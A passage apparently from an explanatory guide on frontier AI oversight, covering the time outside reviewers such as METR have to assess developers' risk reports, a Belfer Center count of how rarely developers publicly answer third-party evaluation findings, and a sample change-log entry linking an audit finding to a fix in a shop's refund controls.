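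Reviewers also have little time. METR began its official review of the roughly five-page section on automated research on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, and published on 8 May. By then, METR had to note that neither the review nor the report applied to Mythos Preview. Nine weeks is quick for a careful review with questions, replies and a publication check, but a full report is much longer than that section, and Anthropic plans a new one every three to six months. If the developer keeps a reliable change log, a reviewer could save time by focusing on the changes since the last version. The reviewer would still need to recheck some unchanged parts, because the gap in the contractor platforms was old.

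### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), the largest count so far, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers had documented some use of 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

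The 86% is the share of findings for which no company publicly reported a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and linked it to the finding. It is not the share that companies ignored, because it would include any problems that developers fixed quietly. An outsider deciding whether to trust a developer would also find it hard to tell a quiet fix from no fix.

The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on sectors such as food, energy and finance. In a threat model, the change log can do part of this job if it links each outside finding to a decision, including a decision to do nothing. For the audit of T1, the shop might write:

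*Version 3.0, 9 December 2026. Trigger: the audit of 2 December found A3 false. P2 version 3.3 now counts earlier refunds on the same order. The auditor repeated the test, and P2 refused the second $100. The head of finance confirmed the limit of $10,000 a week.*
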